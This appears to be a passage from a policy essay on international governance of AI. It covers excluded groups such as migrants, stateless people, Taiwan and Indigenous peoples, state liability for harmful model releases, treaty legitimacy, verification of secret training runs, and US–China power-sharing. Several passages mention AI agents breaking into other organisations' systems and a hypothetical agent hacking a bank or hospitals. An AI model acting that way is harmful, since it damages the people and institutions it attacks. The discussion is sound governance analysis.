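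The United Nations' *International Migrant Stock 2024* counts 304 million people living outside their country of birth. Many have become citizens of their new country, and there is no equally good worldwide count of those who have not. In the United Arab Emirates, an extreme case, about 8.2 million residents, roughly three quarters of the population, were born abroad. They seldom become citizens, and neither do children born there to foreign parents.

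The UAE is also becoming an important location for AI hardware. In May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, a capacity slightly below the output of the country's four nuclear reactors. The following month, the UAE's prime minister announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. Foreign residents, who do most of the country's work, cannot vote even for its advisory council. Emirati citizens also have little control over their government, but they do not risk deportation if they complain. An Indian electrician whose visa depends on a job can lose both for objecting to an employer's use of AI to monitor workers.

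Under Pettit's definition, an Indian electrician who has lived in Abu Dhabi for 25 years belongs to the UAE's people, but the fourth condition fails because the government does not answer to them. Under UAE law, the electrician belongs only to India's people. India's government can raise the matter with the UAE, but Indian inspectors have no authority over Emirati data centres or workplaces.

Defenders of this arrangement can say that migrants come voluntarily, often for much higher wages, and may leave. That is an important difference from the Rohingya. But agreeing to a job does not mean agreeing to every system the government later introduces, and people born in the UAE to foreign parents never chose to move there.

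### Taiwan

Taiwan's 23 million people elect their own government, which controls AI at home about as well as most governments do. Its legislature passed a basic law on AI in December 2025. But only about a dozen states recognise Taiwan diplomatically, and it has no seat at the United Nations. The People's Republic of China, which has held China's seat there since 1971, says it represents Taiwan, although it has never governed the island and is not accountable to the people who live there.

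The fifth condition holds for Taiwan, because Pettit's definition of a people does not require other states to recognise its government. The Taiwanese do, however, lack standing abroad. This matters little for deciding whether Taiwanese schools may use AI tutors, but a great deal for any worldwide agreement on chips, since factories in Taiwan make the majority of the most advanced ones.

### Indigenous peoples

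The United Nations usually cites a figure of 476 million Indigenous people, from a 2019 International Labour Organization study. Most are citizens of a state, and many can vote, but some do not accept that the state has the right to speak for them. *Sovereignty and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Scassa, 2023) draws on the political scientist Peter Russell, who treats sovereignty as a claim that requires both effectiveness and legitimacy. For example, Canada may be able to enforce an AI law on a First Nation's land even if the people living there reject its authority to make one.

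*Indigenous data sovereignty* is the claim that an Indigenous people has the right to govern data about its members, lands and culture, including who may collect the data and what they may do with it. Scassa connects it to self-determination because, in a world that depends on data, a community without control over its data has less control over its future. The claim goes beyond privacy, which mainly protects individuals. Suppose a company trains a model on a community's health records after removing every name. No patient is identifiable, but an insurer could still use the model to charge everyone in the community more.

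Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built speech-recognition software from recordings that Māori speakers contributed. It holds the data under a licence that is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, and requires that the data benefit Māori. But the broadcaster could not stop others from using Māori speech they found elsewhere. Its staff objected when OpenAI released Whisper, a speech model trained on internet data that included Māori speech.

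Members of a community may also disagree about what they want. A Māori speaker might be glad for a foreign company to use her recordings if her phone then understood her language. Even perfect control over its data would give a people no say in how fast companies build frontier models or whether they publish them.

Pettit's theory has some room for Indigenous peoples. It allows a tribal authority to count as a rudimentary state and requires everyone to belong to *at least* one free people, so a person could belong to both a Māori tribe and New Zealand. Both memberships would then satisfy the fifth condition, but the third would fail if the larger state dominated the smaller authority.

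### Children and future people

Children make up 29 per cent of the world's population, according to UNHCR. Nearly all belong to a state, but they cannot vote on AI policies that will affect them for longer than they affect adults. People who are not yet born cannot take part at all. Governments can appoint someone to consider their interests, as Wales has done with a commissioner for future generations, but future people cannot choose that person or object to what is done in their name. A world parliament would have the same problem, so this limits every scheme of human control, not only the sum of national controls.

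### Seats without much power

No major AI forum appears to reserve a vote for stateless people, refugees or migrant workers. The Global Alliance to End Statelessness has more than 180 members, including stateless-led organisations and 28 governments, but it deals with nationality and has no authority over AI. The European Union's AI Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the authorities, regardless of nationality. The Act also treats many AI systems used in asylum and border decisions as high-risk, though the EU has postponed the duties for such systems.

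Indigenous organisations nominate eight of the 16 members of the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues. The forum is not specifically about AI but can make recommendations on it, which governments are free to ignore. Taiwan has a stronger position in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), where it takes part as "Chinese Taipei". APEC adopted an AI initiative in 2025. Its members decide by consensus, so Taiwan can in principle block a text, but APEC's commitments are not binding.

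### Whether these groups are too small to matter

The claim that everyone has a say is false if even one person is excluded, and 4.5 million people, about 0.05 per cent of humanity, are stateless. This standard could be called too strict to be useful, since every political system will sometimes exclude people by mistake, such as when a clerk loses a file. A person whose file is lost can ask a court to restore it, but the Rohingya are excluded by a law that Myanmar's government chose and maintains. Their position fails Pettit's tough-luck test because they have every reason to see a hostile will behind it.

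The objection is much stronger against joint control, in which people together choose between worldwide outcomes. Suppose humanity votes on whether to pause frontier AI, and a share *g* of people cannot take part. Even if they all agreed, they could have reversed the result only if the winning margin among the others was below *g*/(1 − *g*). For 15 million stateless people, that is about 0.2 percentage points. All the groups except children and future people add up to about 860 million, or a tenth of humanity, which gives a margin of about 12 points. These last two figures are far too high, because the groups overlap and many of their members can vote somewhere. Joint control could therefore survive the exclusion of the stateless in most decisions, but it would be unfair to them, and a majority might find it easy to put the risks of a new system on people who had no vote.

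A group's share of the world's population can also understate how much it matters. Taiwan has about 0.3 per cent of the world's population, but in June 2025 its government began requiring companies to get a licence before exporting controlled goods to the Chinese firms Huawei and SMIC. A worldwide limit on AI chips would need that government to enforce it at the factories, even if the government had no vote in setting it.

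## Whether international law and agreements can close the gaps

International law had a rule about cross-border harm long before AI existed. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted south and damaged crops and forests in Washington State. A private company ran the smelter, but Canada agreed to answer for the damage before an arbitration tribunal. In 1941 the tribunal ruled that a state may not use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. Canada paid compensation, and the smelter had to limit its emissions.

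The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, has since developed a broader duty. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), it held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), it described the duty to prevent environmental harm as one of *due diligence*, meaning that a state must use all the means at its disposal to prevent significant damage but need not guarantee success. A state must also assess in advance any industrial project that could seriously harm a neighbour. In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the court applied the duty to climate change. It found that all states have this duty, whatever treaties they have signed, and that a state can breach it by failing to regulate private companies. Advisory opinions are not binding, but this one describes customary law, which binds states.

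### Applying the duty to a harmful release

If the country whose hospitals suffered intrusions brought a claim against the country whose regulator approved the published model, the claimant would have to show that the duty covers software. The Trail ruling concerned fumes, and the climate opinion the environment. The *Corfu Channel* principle is wider, but governments disagree about whether it creates a duty of due diligence in cyberspace. France and the Netherlands accept such a duty, while Britain and the United States have said there is too little state practice to establish one.

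If the duty applies, the claimant has to show that the regulator was careless. This regulator ordered tests and heard objections from residents. If nobody asked what the model could do to hospitals abroad, the regulator probably failed to exercise diligence, because it skipped the equivalent of the assessment *Pulp Mills* requires. The claim would be much weaker if the regulator had tested the model's hacking ability and concluded that it would help defenders more than attackers, because informed people disagree about that balance.

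Causation is harder still to prove. Suppose that 4 in 100 hospitals suffered a serious intrusion each year before the model's release, and 10 in 100 do afterwards. If nothing else has changed, the model accounts for six of the ten intrusions, but nobody can say which six. A court that asks whether the model more likely than not caused the damage could compensate all ten hospitals, including four that would have been attacked anyway, but could compensate none if it required clear and convincing evidence, as the Trail tribunal did. In practice other things do change. If three companies have published similar models, for example, each can argue that the intruders would have succeeded without its model.

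Attribution is easier in this case than in most because a regulator approved the release, which was an official act. A state is not normally responsible for what private intruders or companies do unless it directs or controls them, so the claimant has to rely on the state's own conduct. If thieves had stolen the weights from a company that no regulator was watching, the claimant could point only to the government's inaction and would have to show what a diligent government would have done.

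The claimant also needs a court that can hear the case. The Trail case went ahead because Canada agreed to it, and the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States ended its general acceptance in 1986, and the People's Republic of China has never accepted the court's jurisdiction generally. A country harmed by an American or Chinese model therefore cannot count on a hearing, though either government could still agree to a particular case or to a treaty that sends disputes to the court.

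### Suing the company instead

Hospitals could try to sue the developer directly. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked the mayor to a foreign bribery scandal. The case never went ahead, but even this simple harm to one person raised the questions of which country's courts should hear the claim and whose law should apply. Responsibility is also hard to divide along a supply chain. If a company in South-East Asia builds a medical chatbot on an open American model and the chatbot gives dangerous advice, local law can probably reach the company, but the American developer's liability is unsettled.

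Tran looks for solutions in fields that have faced similar problems. Under the international conventions on nuclear accidents, the plant's operator pays for damage whether or not it was at fault, usually up to a limit, and victims do not have to identify which supplier made the faulty part. Some countries compensate people injured by vaccines from a common fund. Frontier developers could similarly pay into an AI fund, and a hospital would have to show only that an AI-assisted attack had damaged it, not which model the attackers used.

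A compensation fund would solve much of the problem of proof, but it would weaken the incentive to be careful unless riskier developers paid more. Tran also asks why taxpayers should back such a fund, as they do for vaccines, when the risks come from private companies seeking profit. Developers would also have to join it. Tran offers no detailed design because states racing one another have little reason to accept binding liability.

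Countries that buy AI could ask for protection in their contracts. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed at a UN summit there in November 2026 that a frontier developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency. She wanted the power to stop using a product to be a condition of sale. Such a switch would work on a service that Barbados buys, but not on an agent that attacks from abroad or on weights that someone has already downloaded.

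### A fair association of states

Liability deals with harm after it happens. To prevent harm, states would have to agree on common rules, and the rules would have to bind states that later find them inconvenient. Christiano (2015), in *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*, calls a way of making decisions legitimate if it gives people a duty to comply with its decisions because of where they came from, whatever their content. For example, a state that has agreed to share reports of AI accidents must share a report even when it considers that report useless.

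Under the traditional rule of state consent, governments acquire most such duties only by agreeing to them. Christiano keeps the rule but changes it in four ways. The states that consent must represent their people well. Experts may work out the details if they keep to the aims the states have set. The negotiations must be fair. And a state needs reasonable grounds to refuse to join an agreement that serves a *morally mandatory* aim.

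Christiano's list of mandatory aims includes international security, protection from widespread human rights violations, and avoidance of environmental catastrophe. AI is not on the list, but preventing AI-assisted pandemics or attacks on hospitals serves international security. A treaty on AI tutors serves none of these aims, so any state could decline to join one without giving a reason.

Requiring each country's consent lets it work out how a new commitment fits its own institutions. Deciding by a majority of states, with one vote each, would give a person in a tiny country far more weight than a person in India. Counting people instead would let large countries rewrite the laws of small ones. If China and Vietnam settled a shared AI rule by a vote of their combined populations, the Vietnamese would lose whenever opinion divided along national lines, and their courts and agencies would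 have to apply a rule made for another legal system.

Consent means little if one side had no real alternative. Christiano asks for equal bargaining power, which requires equal access to the information that matters to each side and an equal opportunity to walk away. AI negotiations would fail badly on both, because companies in the leading AI states know far more about their models than anyone else does, and most other countries depend on their products. Christiano accepts that full fairness is out of reach for now but suggests two partial remedies. One is to negotiate at open conferences, because rich governments dislike being seen to bully poor ones. The other is for poorer states to bargain as a bloc, as workers do through a trade union.

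### A state that refuses an AI safety treaty

Suppose 120 states draft a treaty under which outside experts test every frontier model before release, developers report serious accidents, and inspectors visit large data centres. One state with frontier developers refuses to join.

By Christiano's rules, whether a government can justifiably refuse to join an AI agreement depends on its reasons. If it claims that AI cannot hurt anyone abroad, the refusal is irrational, since AI agents have already broken into other organisations' systems. Doubting that AI could cause human extinction is more reasonable, because experts are divided. If the government hopes that everyone else will slow down while its own companies continue, it is free-riding, which Christiano calls unscrupulous. If it argues that a rival will hide data centres from inspectors, its reason is acceptable, but it must then propose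 a feasible alternative, such as tracking chips from the factory. It may also object that the burden would be crushing or severely unfair. A poor country that had to pay for its own inspections could make this case more easily than one whose companies lead the industry.

The state might instead prefer its own organisation, as the rival American and Chinese blocs suggest. Christiano allows competing associations unless the split defeats their shared purpose, as it would if some drivers adopted better traffic rules while everyone else kept the old ones. Two testing systems that recognised each other's results would do no harm. But if one system approved the publication of model weights that the other prohibited, the weights would become available in the stricter system's countries too.

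If the reasons are bad, the others may put pressure on the state, but this part of the scheme is weak for AI. The community of states would judge the refusal, and most of them would already want the treaty. They might also lack the means to apply the pressure they are allowed to use. The 120 states could easily shut a small country out of their markets, but the United States could respond by withholding chips and China by withholding rare earths. The rule would therefore bind weak states much more tightly than the United States and China, whose participation matters most.

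### Judging an institution by its conduct

Christiano's scheme also has trouble with governments that do not represent their people, and most of humanity lives under such governments. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, argue that an illegitimate government cannot give an international body legitimacy that the government itself lacks. Requiring every state's consent would also give tyrants a veto. Buchanan and Keohane give more weight to consent from democracies and presume that an institution needs it, but they do not think it is enough. A small democracy may join because staying out would ruin it, and democratic governments tend to neglect foreigners.

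Buchanan and Keohane therefore judge an institution by how it behaves. It must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights. It must provide benefits that states could not get without it, and no feasible alternative should be much better. It must also have integrity, meaning that it keeps to its own procedures and goals. The International Monetary Fund fell short on integrity in the 1990s because it enforced its loan conditions less strictly on countries with powerful patrons. An AI agency would have the same fault if it rejected one company's model but approved an equally dangerous one from a more powerful country.

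Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets these standards, so it must publish the information they need to judge it. Outsiders must also be able to challenge the choice of whom it answers to. The World Bank was highly accountable, but mainly to its largest donors. An AI agency that answered only to the states with frontier developers could be just as accountable and still ignore everyone else who bears the risk.

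Openness is harder for an AI agency than for a trade body. If the agency published exactly how a model had helped testers design a virus, it would help others design one. Buchanan and Keohane treat persistent refusal to release information as a sign of illegitimacy, but some of this agency's refusals would be justified. It could publish its methods, votes and overall results, and show the rest to inspectors from several countries, including countries without frontier developers.

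Buchanan and Keohane's standard suits AI better than Christiano's in one respect, because a developer's home state cannot make an institution illegitimate simply by objecting to it. Christiano's standard, however, gives the people of consenting states, at least democratic ones, a share in making the rules. Under Buchanan and Keohane's, a well-run agency could be legitimate even if most people could only criticise it.

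### Whether only a world state would do

Wood (2015), in *Republican International Relations*, starts from Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination and argues that no association of independent states can be enough to stop strong states from dominating weak ones. Wood sees two problems with trying to make all states equally powerful. Even perfect military defences would leave rich countries able to bully poor ones, and breaking up large countries against their people's will would itself be domination. Wood adds that research on cyber-defence also helps attackers.

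A voluntary league fails for a different reason. Members can leave at will and may not coerce one another, so even if they all respect each other's freedom, weak members are safe only as long as strong ones choose to keep doing so. Republicans count this as domination. Wood concludes that republicans must work towards a global state that guarantees equal rights, enforces them, relieves severe poverty and lets every nation contest decisions.

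The argument gives good reason to distrust voluntary promises about AI. It is less convincing as a case for world government, because Wood counts any league whose members may lawfully coerce one another as closer to a federal state than to a league. Many arrangements fall between voluntary promises and world government. The World Trade Organization, for example, can authorise a member to retaliate against another that breaks trade rules. An AI agency that could cut off a violator's supply of chips would give its members some of the assurance Wood wants, without running their schools or police.

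A full world state could also become the inescapable tyranny that Kant feared. Buchanan and Keohane point out that a federation built from existing states would include many undemocratic ones, so it would begin without the legitimacy it was supposed to provide.

### What governments had agreed by the end of 2026

Many more governments now discuss AI at the UN. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in 2026, up from three in 2017. In August 2025 the Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, to give all countries the same evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every country can speak. According to allAfrica, the Dialogue first met in July 2026, and 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion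 on AI before.

At the Barbados summit, held in Bridgetown on 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked states to develop a global framework for managing AI risk within a year, backed by "independent and credible oversight" (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and basic transparency. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to pursue it. The summit's Bridgetown Call concerns investment in poorer countries' AI capacity (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips.

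Two weeks earlier, France had launched the Paris Call. Its signatories acknowledge that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the first signatories. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). By 23 November, President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among the signatories, and argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to gain access to markets. That condition would give the Call some force, but governments would have to write it into their own laws.

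| Initiative | What it offers | What it binds anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Common evidence | Nothing |
| Global Dialogue | A forum for all countries | Nothing |
| Guterres's framework | A proposal for shared tests and oversight | Nothing unless states adopt binding rules |
| Bridgetown Call | An appeal for investment | Nothing |
| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate", incident alerts, shutdown mechanisms | A public promise, with no deadlines or common risk limits |
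| American code of conduct, September 2026 | AI companies' safety commitments | A voluntary promise |
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | Protection of human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Legal duties for states that ratify it, but not for national defence |

Promises without legal force can lead to binding rules. A 1985 convention on the ozone layer set no limits on any chemical, but a treaty two years later did. That treaty required support from the main producers' governments. On 19 November 2026 President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. As long as that is American policy, a binding framework would leave out the country with most of the world's AI compute.

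China's position sounds more welcoming. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, calls for a system centred on the UN. Its contributors came from Chinese companies and state bodies as well as foreign universities. But China could support a UN system without accepting foreign inspectors in its data centres, and American critics doubt that China would keep its word.

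### The security case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that a treaty would help China and hurt the United States. In their view, American courts and agencies would enforce it at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that its own members could ignore it. They add that China is behind in frontier models and hardware, so slowing everyone else down would help it catch up. They also argue that inspectors could not verify compliance, because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any visible change in the equipment.

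Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control, and Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that spread civilian nuclear technology, some of which later helped weapons programmes. They propose instead to deny China and its allies chips, software, cloud services and talent for as long as Western countries dominate the supply, which they estimate will be five to ten years. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the middle section, which contains the argument about verification, but this has no bearing on the argument's merit.

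States may cheat on agreements. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. But in 1987 the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, and they destroyed 2,692 of them under each other's inspection. Russia later broke that treaty, and the United States left it in 2019, but those missiles had already been destroyed.

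What matters is how likely a cheat is to be caught and how much it would then lose. Suppose that a secret training run gains a state *G* if nobody detects it and costs it *L* if somebody does, and that *p* is the chance of detection. Cheating pays on average if

(1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*, or *p* < *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If the gain is three times the loss, inspectors need a better than 75 per cent chance of detecting the run. A 30 per cent chance each year would give them a 76 per cent chance over four years, but a training run takes months. If a secret run could give a state a decisive advantage, the gain, *G*, would be enormous, and hardly any inspection system would be good enough. Dodge and Hochberg's case is therefore strongest against a treaty that limits the race for dominance, and weaker against one that requires accident reports or tests of whether AI systems can help with biological weapons.

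Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on tracking. To deny China advanced chips, the United States and its allies have to know where the chips go, and they describe smuggling and access through foreign cloud services as serious leaks. If governments cannot track chips well enough for a treaty, they will struggle to enforce a blockade. A blockade does have the advantage of not needing the rival's cooperation.

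### Ozone and nuclear weapons

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which covers CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows one way states can share a burden. Rich countries cut back first. Poorer countries had ten more years, and from the early 1990s a common fund paid their extra costs, but eventually everyone had to stop. Members could not trade the chemicals freely with non-members, which gave outsiders a reason to join, and every UN member state eventually did. The parties have since phased out about 99 per cent of these chemicals.

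The protocol can also bind parties to limits they voted against. If negotiation fails, two-thirds of the parties can tighten the limits on a chemical already covered, provided that majorities of both the developing and the developed countries agree. States consented to this procedure in advance, and the need for both majorities prevents rich countries from using it against poor ones, or the reverse.

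The Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968, divided states into two permanent ranks. The five that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 could keep them, while the others had to renounce them and accept inspections. In return, the others received a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of negotiations on disarmament. The treaty has probably made everyone safer, since only nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963. But the five still have their arsenals, and the others cannot make them disarm.

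*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency that would set safety standards and inspect data centres. Only countries that complied could import large numbers of the best AI chips. These are roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so the scheme would not affect ordinary computers. They also become outdated quickly, so a country could not stockpile enough to ignore the rules for long. Because a handful of allied countries control the supply, few governments would have to agree before the scheme could start.

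That last advantage is also the main objection, because a small group of suppliers would decide who may build frontier AI. Belfield acknowledges that critics could see the same unfair divide as in the nuclear treaty. The scheme could be fairer if suppliers had to pass the same inspections as importers and importers could vote on the standards. Without these changes, it would reduce dangerous releases by giving a few states more power over the rest.

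An AI treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol's common end point and its fund, but not all the conditions that made the protocol work. Companies could replace CFCs at a bearable cost, but there is no substitute for a frontier model that might decide a war. Scientists can also detect CFC emissions by sampling the air, a method that wouldn't reveal a secret training run. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and others soon traced much of the increase to eastern China, after which emissions fell.

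### Sharing power before anyone has won

States may find it easier to make a fair deal before they know who would benefit from an unfair one. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that the United States and China could agree now that whichever develops superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might well prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything, but once one of them has developed superintelligence first, it has no reason to sign such an agreement.

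A guaranteed 20 per cent share and a 20 per cent chance of getting everything have the same average, so a state prefers the guarantee only if each additional part of a share is worth less to it than the one before. Suppose a state values a share *s* at √*s*. The guarantee is then worth √0.2 ≈ 0.45, and the gamble only 0.2. The state should accept the guarantee unless it puts its chance of winning above 45 per cent. An equal split between two states is worth √0.5 ≈ 0.71 to each, so each should accept it unless it puts its chance above 71 per cent. If both governments are overconfident and put their chances at 75 per cent, neither signs.

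The United States already has far more AI compute than China, so the uncertainty the deal depends on may be shrinking. The winner would also have to keep a promise that nobody could still enforce. One partial solution is to divide the means of control beforehand. Belfield describes chips that would start a large training run only after several parties had approved it cryptographically. Each party would then have a veto before anyone had won, but only over those chips.

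The bargain MacAskill and Moorhouse describe is between the United States and China, which together have only about a fifth of the world's population. If they divided the future between themselves, everyone else would face two possible masters instead of one. The agreement would protect the rest of the world only if other states were also parties to it, with shares and vetoes of their own.

### How treaties affect the five conditions

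Common rules can strengthen governments' control at home. Shared tests would let a health ministry find out what a foreign model can do, and pooled chips would let it run one itself. Binding rules help most with harms that cross borders and with competitive races, because each government can then restrain its own companies knowing that others must do the same. In the model of 20 states, any penalty worth more than 5 would make every government refuse the harmful project, whatever the rest did.

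The effect of international agreements on domination depends on who writes them. A treaty negotiated by equals can protect Peru or Kenya from threats that neither could resist alone. But if the leading AI states draft a treaty for everyone else, it can turn their present advantage into a legal right, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did for five states. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports Guterres's complaint that most states have had little say in the AI that will shape their futures. Giving these states seats at a conference is a start, but it does little for governments that are in no position to reject the resulting agreement.

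Treaties do not make governments answer to their peoples. A ban that an autocrat signs may make the autocrat's subjects safer, but it gives them no part in the decision. Even citizens of democracies lose some influence, because they can affect an international agency only through a parliament, a minister and a delegation. A treaty could let individuals bring complaints, as the European Convention on Human Rights does. Those complaints could stop some abuses, but they would not give the complainants control over the government that represents them in the next negotiation.

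This problem is worse for people whom no state represents. A compensation fund could pay a stateless Rohingya family for harm done by AI, but no delegation would have negotiated the payment on the family's behalf. Even a whole population can have to follow rules it could not help negotiate. Taiwan is not a party to the Montreal Protocol, but its government phased out the banned chemicals, partly because its manufacturers would otherwise have faced trade restrictions.
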